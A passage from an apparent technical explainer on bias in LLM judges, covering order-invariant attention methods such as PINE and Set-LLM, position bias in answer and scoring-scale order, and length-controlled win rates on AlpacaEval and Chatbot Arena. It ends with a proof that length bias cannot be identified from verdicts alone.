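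The proof of invariance is by induction on the layers. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is, not on the order of the answers. Suppose the vectors entering some layer don't depend on the order. The queries, keys and values don't depend on it either, since the model computes them token by token. The same is true of the importance scores, which use no positions, and of the new positions, which are computed from the scores. The output of attention is therefore the same for either order, and so is the output of the layer, since the remaining operations act on each token separately. This holds through the last layer, so the verdict doesn't depend on the order. The proof needs both changes, because with either the old mask or the old positions, the first layer's output would depend on the order.

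### What PINE does for accuracy

A useless judge could also be unaffected by answer order, so accuracy matters too. Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs that each have a known better answer. Without PINE, swapping the answers changed the verdict of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on 17.7% of all pairs and 27.6% of the reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and programming. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning pairs, and its mean column averages the two fixed orders.

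| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Mean | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 43.3% | 57.2% | 50.3% | 48.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 42.8% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 62.1% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
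| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE gains 8 to 10 points over the shuffled order in most cases. For Llama 3 8B, the gain is 8.1 points over the shuffled order but about a quarter of a point over the mean of the two fixed orders. These baselines should be about equal, since shuffling gives each pair an equal chance of appearing in either order. But Llama 3 8B and three other judges score lower with shuffling than in either fixed order. Across the nine judges, PINE's average gain is 7.1 points over the shuffled order and 3.6 points over the mean.

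Chance can't account for the low shuffled scores, because the reasoning set has more than a thousand pairs. Wang and colleagues' appendix doesn't explain the anomaly, but its breakdown of the shuffled and PINE results by dataset suggests one possible cause. The shuffled score of 65.3% is the unweighted average of 54.5% on mathematics and about 76% on programming, although programming has about twice as many pairs. If the scores for the fixed orders gave every pair equal weight, they would look better by comparison. Weighting the shuffled score the same way raises it to about 69%, which closes only half the gap.

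A better comparison for PINE is judging both orders, which is also order-invariant. Wang and colleagues tested this method, which they call permutation, on two judges. On the reasoning pairs, Llama 3 8B scored 69.0% and Qwen 1.5 7B scored 58.2%, which were 4.4 and 4.8 points below their scores with PINE. Across all of RewardBench, PINE led by only 0.8 and 0.2 points. PINE therefore seems to help with judging reasoning beyond removing the order effect, possibly because the model can consider each answer in light of the other. Elsewhere it is about as accurate as judging both orders.

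PINE took about twice as long as a single ordinary run on pairs of answers, though Wang and colleagues had not optimized their code. The architectural approach saves time compared with running every order only when a prompt contains many items. With 20 documents, PINE took about eight times as long as one ordinary run, while running every order would be infeasible.

PINE also made some models slightly worse at following instructions. They sometimes answered the user's question instead of comparing the two answers, or gave the verdict in the wrong format. It also led them to put too much weight on helpfulness in safety comparisons.

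### Set-LLM and Set-Based Prompting: keeping the answers apart

Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM gives both answers the same position, so neither has to be placed nearer. It first removes the ordinary positions and the causal mask, which leaves a model that ignores word order. It then uses two components to restore the order within each answer.

The first component, *SetPE*, numbers positions so that the words within an answer have an order but the answers do not. If the question takes up positions 0 to 5, every answer starts at position 6, and the numbering continues after the answers.

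SetPE alone would mix up the answers. Suppose one person finds Paris great and London awful, and another finds the reverse. If each person's two opinions are numbered from the same starting point, "Paris" and "London" share a position, and so do "great" and "awful". Both people's statements then consist of the same words at the same positions, so the model can't distinguish which adjective goes with which city. The second component, *SetMask*, prevents this by blocking attention between answers. The model's representation of "great" can then depend on the city in its own sentence but not on the other one. SetMask alone wouldn't be enough, because ordinary position numbers would still show which answer came first.

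The proof is short in matrix notation. Let the rows of X be the token vectors, and let P be the matrix that reorders the rows when the answers change places. SetPE gives every token the same number before and after the swap, so the new input is PX. SetMask depends only on which tokens share an answer, so the attention weights A become PAPᵀ. With W as the matrix that produces the values, the output of the layer is

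$$(PAP^{\mathsf T})(PX)W = P\,(AXW),$$

because PᵀP is the identity. Swapping the answers therefore reorders the rows of the output and changes nothing else. The tokens that produce the verdict belong to neither answer, so their rows stay the same.

Unlike PINE, Set-LLM requires training, because the new mask and positions differ greatly from what the model learned. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on ARC-Challenge. The ordinary version answered 55.2% of questions correctly with the answer choices in random order, but only 23.7% correctly in every order. Set-LLM scored 57.8% regardless of order, or 65.0% after extra training on about 10,000 general instructions. The same extra training barely helped the ordinary model.

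The gain in accuracy does not hold for larger models on this benchmark. With Gemma 7B, Set-LLM scored 83.5%, the same as the ordinary model in random order, while a majority vote over all orders reached 85.6%. Set-LLM still needed only one run, and its accuracy did not drop in the worst order, where the ordinary model fell to 64.3%.

These were all multiple-choice questions, and Egressy and Stühmer did not test Set-LLM as a judge. They consider multiple choice representative of judging, but an option in a science question is usually a few words long, and the model can assess it against the question alone. A judge often has to compare two long answers point by point. With SetMask, the model cannot compare the answers while it reads them, only in the tokens that come afterwards.

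Separating the options in this way can lower accuracy. In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) introduced an earlier method, Set-Based Prompting, which also numbers the options from the same starting point and blocks attention between them, but doesn't train the model. They ran the ordinary models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the options in all 24 orders. For Llama 2 models, the accuracy of Set-Based Prompting fell within the middle half of those 24 results or above it. For Llama 3, it was as low as in the worst order. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that accuracy can fall because the model has less information when it can't process one option in light of another, and because the altered input is unlike its training data.

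Wang and colleagues' results for judging support the same conclusion. They tested an older method that isolates the answers and gives them the same positions, again without training. With it, Llama 3 8B scored 56.5% on the reasoning pairs of RewardBench, compared with 73.4% with PINE. Training might make up the difference, but this has not yet been shown for a judge.

*RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) compromises by letting the answers draw on each other, as PINE does, but replacing the importance scores with one fixed order, such as alphabetical order. This makes it faster than PINE and keeps it closer to the model's normal operation. When a token in one answer draws on the others, RoToR rotates the fixed order so that the token's own answer comes last. The verdict, however, always draws on the answers in the same order. If that order is alphabetical, any preference for near or distant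 text may become a preference for certain opening words, as it does when a user sorts the answers in the prompt.

| Method | Attention between answers | Where the model places the answers | Extra training | Published test on judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINE | In both directions | By importance | No | RewardBench |
| RoToR | In both directions | In one fixed order | No | None |
| Set-Based Prompting | None | At the same starting position | No | None |
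| Set-LLM | None | At the same starting position | Yes | None |

### From the theorem to a working judge

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and these small differences grow from layer to layer. LLMs usually run in 16-bit formats, which keep only two or three significant digits. Egressy and Stühmer trained their models in such a format but had to test them with 32-bit numbers, which makes each run slower. They then observed no inconsistencies. Yoon and colleagues point out a further weakness in PINE. Its importance scores fall within such a narrow range that rounding to 16 bits often makes different scores equal. When two scores tie, the original order may determine the outcome.

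Labels can also reintroduce order. In RewardBench's prompt, the answers are labeled A and B, and the judge replies with a letter. The theorems cover moving whole blocks of text but not swapping their labels, so a judge that favors the letter A would still be biased. Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbers from their options for this reason and had the model write out its choice. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbering the options improved accuracy but broke the guarantee. A judge comparing two long essays can hardly repeat the better one in full, so it needs either a neutral way to identify the winner or a second run with the labels swapped.

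Only the developer of a closed model can change its attention mask or positions. Even for open models, McIlroy-Young and colleagues had to write separate code for each model family. No developer appears to have announced a judge with an order-invariant architecture, and the 2026 studies of position bias instead measure it, predict it or average over orders. For most users, judging both orders is the only exact method available.

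An order-invariant judge can still be wrong. RewardBench includes a set of difficult chat comparisons, many of which pair a correct answer with a tempting but worse one. Llama 3 8B chose the better answer in 41.6% of these pairs when the order was shuffled and in 41.5% with PINE, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. PINE removed the effect of order, but the model's preference for the worse answers had little to do with order.

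Sometimes order should matter. Yoon and colleagues give the example of "none of the above", which makes no sense as the first option in a list. They use the answer of whichever model is more confident, the ordinary one or the order-invariant one, with a small advantage for the ordinary model. This improves accuracy on mixed tasks, but it reintroduces a model that depends on order. Order shouldn't matter when a judge compares two independent answers to the same question. A judge that compares a draft with its revision might need to know which came first, but the prompt could state that.

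### Does reasoning make this unnecessary?

Few people will want to alter the architecture if newer models lose their position bias when they reason before answering. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They put the correct option in the same position for every question, repeated the test for each of the four positions, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. When the models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2.

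Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length as nearly immune to position bias. That conclusion rests mainly on DeepSeek-V3.2, whose bias shrank when they turned on its reasoning, because DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias. The improvement also depends on language. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese.

A model can be equally accurate in every position without being invariant to order. After a reordering, it could answer many questions differently and still score the same overall if its gains and losses cancelled out. Order can also affect a judgment between two nearly equal essays much more than the answer to a multiple-choice question, which has one correct option that reasoning can find. So far, training hasn't guaranteed exact invariance either. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained models against the most harmful order of the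 examples in a prompt, which made them more robust but did not provide that guarantee.

### The order of a scoring scale

Position bias could occur even in pointwise judging, where the judge reads only one answer, because the prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each and the judge has to choose from that list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether six open-weight models favour certain positions in the list.

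Each judge saw a five-point scale in ten orders: the five rotations of 1 to 5 and the five rotations of 5 to 1. Every score appeared twice in every place, so a judge with no position bias would choose each place 20% of the time, however generous or strict it was. On the news summaries of SummEval, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of two OpenAI open-weight models, chose the first place 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, was close to even.

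The order of the criteria matters too. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference between two positions in the list was 0.80 points on the five-point scale. A judge with no preference among the places on the scale could still have this bias.

Changing the temperature made little difference to the judge's preference for certain positions on the scale. More reasoning effort did not reliably reduce this bias, and telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Showing the judge worked examples of answers at both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

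Averaging over different orders works better. Compared with ten runs in the usual order, ten balanced orders brought the scores closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for strongly biased judges. Ten random orders did about as well, and three balanced orders gave 70% of the benefit. But none of these schemes makes the result fully independent of the order, because a five-point scale has 120 possible orders and even the balanced set guarantees only that each score appears equally often in each position.

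On 15% to 41% of prompts, using balanced orders instead of the usual one also changed which of four answers scored highest. This overstates the effect of bias, because at temperature zero, ten runs in the same order mostly return the same whole number. Several answers will therefore often share the top score, and averaging over different orders breaks those ties. The rate was 21% to 38% even for GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost no overall preference for any position.

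### Why position is a special case

Judging both orders and changing the architecture rely on the same fact: swapping two answers is an exact operation that leaves their quality untouched. A computer can perform it without error, and everyone agrees on how the right verdict should respond, since the better answer is still the better one. There are also finitely many orders. If f(x) is the judge's log-odds in favour of a given answer for the prompt x, and G is the set of all reorderings, the average

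$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} f(gx)$$

is exactly invariant. Reordering the prompt beforehand only rearranges the terms of the sum. PINE and Set-LLM obtain the same invariance without calculating every term, because they apply the symmetry inside each layer.

No comparable method exists for length. Making a judge invariant to length in the same way would require an operation that lengthens or shortens any answer without changing its quality. Cutting off the end removes content. A model asked to rewrite the answer may drop a qualification, add an error or improve the explanation, and no program can certify that it did none of these. Zhou and colleagues had to recheck their rewritten pairs for this reason, and they discarded many. Averaging over all versions of an answer is also impossible, because it has countless possible paraphrases of every length.

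Authorship has the same problem. Deleting the author's name from the prompt removes the name completely and does no harm, but a judge can still recognise a familiar style or simply prefer it. Removing the style requires rewriting the text, and the rewriting model has a style of its own. If the judge and the rewriter belong to the same model family, every answer may look to the judge like its own work. This treats the answers equally only if the rewriting improved or damaged them equally.

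Some features of presentation lie in between. A program can remove bold type completely, and for ordinary prose this probably changes little. But formatting sometimes carries meaning, as when an answer bolds the one dangerous step in a list of instructions. Someone then has to judge whether the answer is still as good without the bold type, which is never necessary when swapping the order of two answers.

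Removing one bias exactly can even produce another. PINE calculates an answer's importance score by dividing the attention the answer receives by its number of tokens. In pilot experiments, Wang and colleagues added up the attention without dividing, and a length bias replaced the models' position bias. A longer answer has more tokens to receive attention, so it tends to get a higher total and be placed nearer the verdict. The proof of order invariance doesn't use the division, so it holds for this version too.

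## Can length bias be corrected statistically?

An analyst can correct for length by adjusting the scores instead of the answers. Using a program to shorten the answers would risk changing their content. The usual method is to estimate how much length contributed to the verdicts and subtract it. The best-known version, from 2024, corrects scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot.

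For each instruction in AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval's creators randomized the order of the answers but did not control for length, because people in their data also preferred longer answers. Once the leaderboard was public, developers could raise a model's score by making its answers longer.

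### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, it predicts

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh(\Delta_x/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

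This is the Bradley–Terry model with two extra terms. In the length term, Δ is how much longer the tested model's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. Because tanh levels off at 1, an answer that is longer by 3s gains hardly more than one that is longer by 2s. The instruction term allows for a model doing relatively better on some instructions than on others, and its γ describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline.

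Dubois and colleagues estimated γ once from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fitted the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model would not change the old scores. To get the corrected score, they set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and averaged the predictions over all instructions:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \times \operatorname{mean}_x\ \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big).$$

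Here is an example with three instructions and invented numbers. The model term is −0.4 throughout, so the tested model is slightly worse than the baseline, and φ is 1.

| Instruction term | Length difference, in standard deviations | Length term | Predicted chance of winning | Chance with the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | +1.5 | +0.91 | 75% | 55% |
| 0 | +1.0 | +0.76 | 59% | 40% |
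| −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.46 | 19% | 27% |
| **Average** | | | **51%** | **41%** |

This model ties with the baseline on raw win rate but falls behind after the correction. The correction raises its chance of winning on the third instruction, where its answer was the shorter one. The corrected score still behaves like a win rate, because the baseline scores 50% against itself and swapping the model and the baseline turns 41% into 59%.

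On the real leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which gave short answers, rose 20 places, while several wordy open models fell eight. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but with a p-value of 0.07, the increase could be due to chance. Arena's voters also prefer longer answers, so a ranking closer to theirs is not necessarily free of length bias.

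### What the correction left behind

Dubois and colleagues also tested the correction directly by asking the same models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible, then comparing the win rates. These are the win rates, in percent, for four of their six models.

| Model | Raw: detailed | Raw: normal | Raw: concise | Corrected: detailed | Corrected: normal | Corrected: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
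| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |

The correction works almost perfectly for Mixtral. It cuts GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10, but the older GPT-4's only from 14 to 12. Across the six models, the spread relative to the average score falls from 25% to 10%. Even after the correction, asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raises its score from well below the older GPT-4's normal score to the same level.

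The correction reduces length bias but doesn't eliminate it. It is harder to say how much of the remaining change in score is bias, because asking for detail can improve an answer and asking for brevity can remove something useful. An ideal correction would leave those real differences in the score.

The regression also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters, except those that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length. The short answers then lose and the full ones win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected one of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model first. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three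 times the raw figure, and had no noticeable effect on models whose answers had not been cut this way.

They compared two other corrections that users had proposed. One averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones. It was a little less effective against verbosity prompts, and the truncation trick raised its score by 40.8 points. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. The trick raised its score by only 3.6 points, the smallest gain among the corrections compared, but its results no longer behave like win rates.

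### Overcorrection

The regression removes everything that goes with length, including the useful content of longer answers. Suppose a model's answers are one unit longer than the baseline's and otherwise equally good. A fair judge would add 0.5 in log-odds for the extra content, and the actual judge adds another 0.3 for length alone. The regression estimates φ as 0.8. The raw win rate is σ(0.8) = 69%, a fair one would be σ(0.5) = 62%, and the corrected one is σ(0) = 50%. Here the corrected score is further from the fair one than the raw score.

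Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared the corrected scores with human preferences. They had three models answer the AlpacaEval instructions under three prompts. One asked for brevity, one asked for detail, and a "Quality Enhancement" prompt asked for detail, relevance and logic. Twenty-five technology workers compared the answers with the GPT-4 Turbo baseline, with five of them judging each answer.

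Hu and colleagues also proposed an alternative, AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of similar length. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares each tested answer with the reference in the same band. The table gives the win rates in percent under both schemes.

| Answers | People | Raw judge | Length-controlled | People, similar length | Judge, similar length |
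|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
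| Qwen 1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.6 | 48.9 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

On average, the raw judge's score is 3.9 points from the human figure, and the length-controlled score is 13.6 points away. The raw judge penalized concise answers, but less than people did for all three models, so the correction had no excess penalty to remove.

Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. That is a little unfair to the length-controlled score, which estimates what would happen if the answers were equally long. Human verdicts on answers of very different lengths don't measure that. Comparing the score with human verdicts on answers of similar length is fairer, and lowers the average error to 8.3 points. But the judge's own verdicts on the same matched pairs are only about 1 point from the human ones.

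The problem is clearest with the enhanced GPT-4 answers. People preferred them to the reference 58.9% of the time when lengths were similar, so the prompt had improved more than their length. The length-controlled score of 49.4% doesn't reflect that improvement. The correction also overrates concise Llama answers, giving them 25.7% when people preferred them only 7.2% of the time at similar length.

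Extrapolation may be part of the problem. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote within the 0–200 band, its answers averaged 146 words, against 364 for the baseline. Answers that short provide few comparisons at equal length, so the regression has to estimate the equal-length result from the slope at other lengths. The correction raised these answers' win rate from 20.7% to 43.8%. The corrected rate rose steadily to 54.3% over the next three bands, then dropped to 36.2% in the last, where answers averaged 913 words. All these answers came from one model, so the 18-point range means either that the correction missed much of the effect of length or that the model writes much better at some lengths than at others.

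Comparing answers of similar length has weaknesses too. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers won only 29.6% of the time against its own answers in the same length band, where one might expect about 50%. The bands are probably too wide, since the lowest includes both 40-word and 190-word answers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a reference to a given length may also change its quality. The judge and people agreed closely on win rates, but this doesn't show that they chose the same answers.

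The method is still useful for checking how much of an improvement is due to length. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, tends to make answers longer. It raised the win rate of TÜLU 2 70B, an open model, by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points against references of similar length, so most of the gain did not come from length.

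### Length, information and filler

Hu and colleagues explain the preference for length by splitting an answer's quality into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x).$$

Here z is the answer and x is the instruction. *Desirability*, D, is the probability that a judge would accept the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and by definition doesn't depend on length. *Information mass*, H, is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy. Longer answers usually contain more information, and on this account that is why judges prefer them.

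To test this, they changed one part while trying to keep the other constant. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times tripled its length but added no information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%, so GPT-4 Turbo was not judging by length alone. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, although their information mass was similar to the original's. Prompting for more thorough coverage raised both the information mass and the win rate.

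Desirability and information mass are harder to separate than the formula implies. From the 600–800 band to the 800–1,000 band, GPT-4's information mass rose but its raw win rate fell from 71.2% to 67.0%. Under the formula, this can happen only if the longest answers are less desirable, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that makes desirability independent of length. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the information is useful or true.

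A judge can reject obvious filler and still overvalue elaboration. Three of Soumik's five judges preferred longer answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had produced by expanding the originals to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. None of the strategies Soumik tried, such as scoring rubrics and step-by-step reasoning, reduced the preference for length in every judge. Even the direction of the length bias varies from judge to judge, so a coefficient estimated for one judge is of little use for another.

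*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of answers about images and other media were more vulnerable to wordier versions with the same meaning than to changes in order. Informativeness can also mislead such judges. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges chose the right answer more than 65% of the time on a set where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. A length correction would not catch a short answer packed with false details, and it would penalize a long answer that was thorough and right.

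If human preference is the standard, a judge's preference for length is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, measured a preference for longer responses of 17.3% in LLM judges and 12.9% in people. Matching people would remove 4.4 points, while setting the length effect to zero would remove all 17.3. To measure the excess, an analyst needs human votes or some other reference, because without further assumptions they can't separate bias from quality using the judge's verdicts alone. Developers who penalize length when training a reward model also have to choose how much of the length effect to remove.

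### Correcting human votes

Chatbot Arena goes further and corrects the human votes themselves. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced *style control*, which adds length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking. The length feature is

$$z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B},$$

which LMSYS then rescales. An extra 20 tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, z is 0.02, and for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33. Three similar features count headings, bold passages and lists. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this one has a single length coefficient for all models.

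LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports a coefficient of 0.249 for length, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, then one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by about 28%. Without length in the model, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, because answers with lists tend to be longer and the coefficient included part of the effect of length. After the correction, the small model Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

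LMSYS described this as separating substance from style, but acknowledged that some habits, such as explaining reasoning step by step, can make an answer both longer and better. In those cases, style control takes away credit that the model earned. The corrected ranking is useful for estimating how models would compare if they wrote alike, but it is not necessarily a better measure of ability. A similar adjustment to the French Compar:IA votes brought the ranking no closer to external benchmarks.

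Arena, the company that now runs the site, later extended the correction to emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which looks like a taste for flattery or cheerfulness. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, and Arena suggests that this happens when users ask a chatbot to mock them. In those conversations the user wanted the tone, so it would be a mistake to treat it as only style. The same applies to length when someone asks for a long essay.

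### What leaderboards do in 2026

According to Arena's *FAQ*, style control remains part of the ranking, and the company, formerly LMArena, has published the code. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the company returned its web search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A correction fitted to one kind of question can therefore be wrong for another, and the same could be true of different topics within ordinary chat.

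In May 2026, Arena added two further terms for battles that start in the middle of a normal conversation. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when it comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts human votes for length, formatting and loading time. Adjusting for loading time is the easiest to justify, because it isn't part of the answer.

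Researchers still use the length-controlled win rate for LLM judges. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) reports that this metric removes length bias and stays within 1 or 2 points of the raw win rate. Translations of the same text usually have similar lengths, so there was probably little bias to correct. The correction would also change little for the 21 judges whose verdicts Norman and colleagues found to be almost uncorrelated with length.

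None of these leaderboards appears to report how much of the length effect is left after the correction. Their own regressions can't provide the answer. In an ordinary logistic regression, the best-fitting length coefficient satisfies

$$\sum_i z_i\,(y_i - p_i) = 0,$$

where y is 1 if answer A won comparison i and 0 if it lost, and p is the predicted probability that it would win. The prediction errors therefore have no overall association with the length feature, however strongly the voters or the judge react to length. An analyst who looks for a remaining average effect in the same data will always find zero, even if the correction is too strong for history questions and too weak for programming.

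Measuring the bias that remains after correction requires deliberately changing the length of answers, as Dubois and colleagues did through their prompts, and having people check whether the content changed too. LMSYS announced in 2024 that it planned randomized trials of length and formatting. When Arena extended the correction to tone, it still described its analysis as observational.

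## Can quality and bias be told apart from the verdicts alone?

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu and colleagues prove that the limits of length correction apply whichever regression is used. If every answer has its own unknown quality, no one can tell from the verdicts alone how much of a judge's preference for long answers is bias and how much is a response to better content. In statistical terms, the bias is not identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine its value.

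### Different explanations of the same verdicts

Xu and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model with a free quality score θ for each answer. The probability that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big).$$

Here x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, c is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and κ is the advantage of standing first. Now choose any number δ, add δ to the quality of every elaborate answer, and subtract δ from the bias:

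$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \delta x_i, \qquad c' = c - \delta.$$

Apart from position, the formula uses only one number for each answer, its quality plus any bonus for elaboration. The change leaves that number as it was:

$$\theta_i' + c' x_i = \theta_i + \delta x_i + c\,x_i - \delta x_i = \theta_i + c\,x_i.$$

The terms with δ cancel, so the old and new values give every possible verdict the same probability, and no set of verdicts can be evidence for one over the other. The verdicts determine only κ and the sum θ + cx, which is the *apparent quality* of each answer, and they determine that sum only up to a constant added to every answer.

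In this example, a judge compares three answers. A is plain, while B and C are elaborate. Their true qualities are 2, 1.5 and 0, and the judge adds 0.8 for elaboration. If position has no effect, A beats B 43% of the time, A beats C 77% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time. Every row of this table predicts exactly those percentages.

| Assumed bias c | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C | Ranking |
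|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2 | 0.3 | −1.2 | A, B, C |
| 0.8 (the truth) | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 0 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.8 | B, A, C |
| −2.0 | 2 | 4.3 | 2.8 | B, C, A |

The best answer is A if the judge is biased by 0.8 and B if it is unbiased. B stays ahead of C in every row because both are elaborate and the bias affects them equally. We can use the verdicts to rank answers within each group, but not across the two groups.

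Software will still return a single value for c. Analysts usually add a prior, which pulls the scores and the bias towards zero, and the prior then picks one row from the infinitely long version of this table. Xu and colleagues derive which one it picks. With φ for apparent quality, N for the number of answers, and λ and 1/τ² for the strength of the priors on quality and bias, the estimate is

$$\hat c = \frac{\lambda N\, \mathrm{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\lambda N\, \mathrm{Var}(x) + 1/\tau^2} \;\approx\; c + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta, x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

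The approximation holds when there are many answers. Its last term is the average difference in true quality between elaborate and plain answers. The estimate is therefore right only if elaborate answers are on average as good as plain ones, and the verdicts can't show whether they are.

In the example they are worse, averaging 0.75 compared with 2. With Xu and colleagues' settings (λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1), the estimated bias is −0.39. The analyst would conclude that the judge is biased against elaboration, and correcting for this supposed bias would increase B's undeserved lead over A from 0.3 to 0.7.

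Statisticians have long known that a free parameter for each person or test item can absorb the effect of any fixed trait. Xu and colleagues say they offer "no theorem that would surprise a psychometrician", but they object that people who correct LLM judges report the coefficient as if they had measured it.

### More verdicts and more judges

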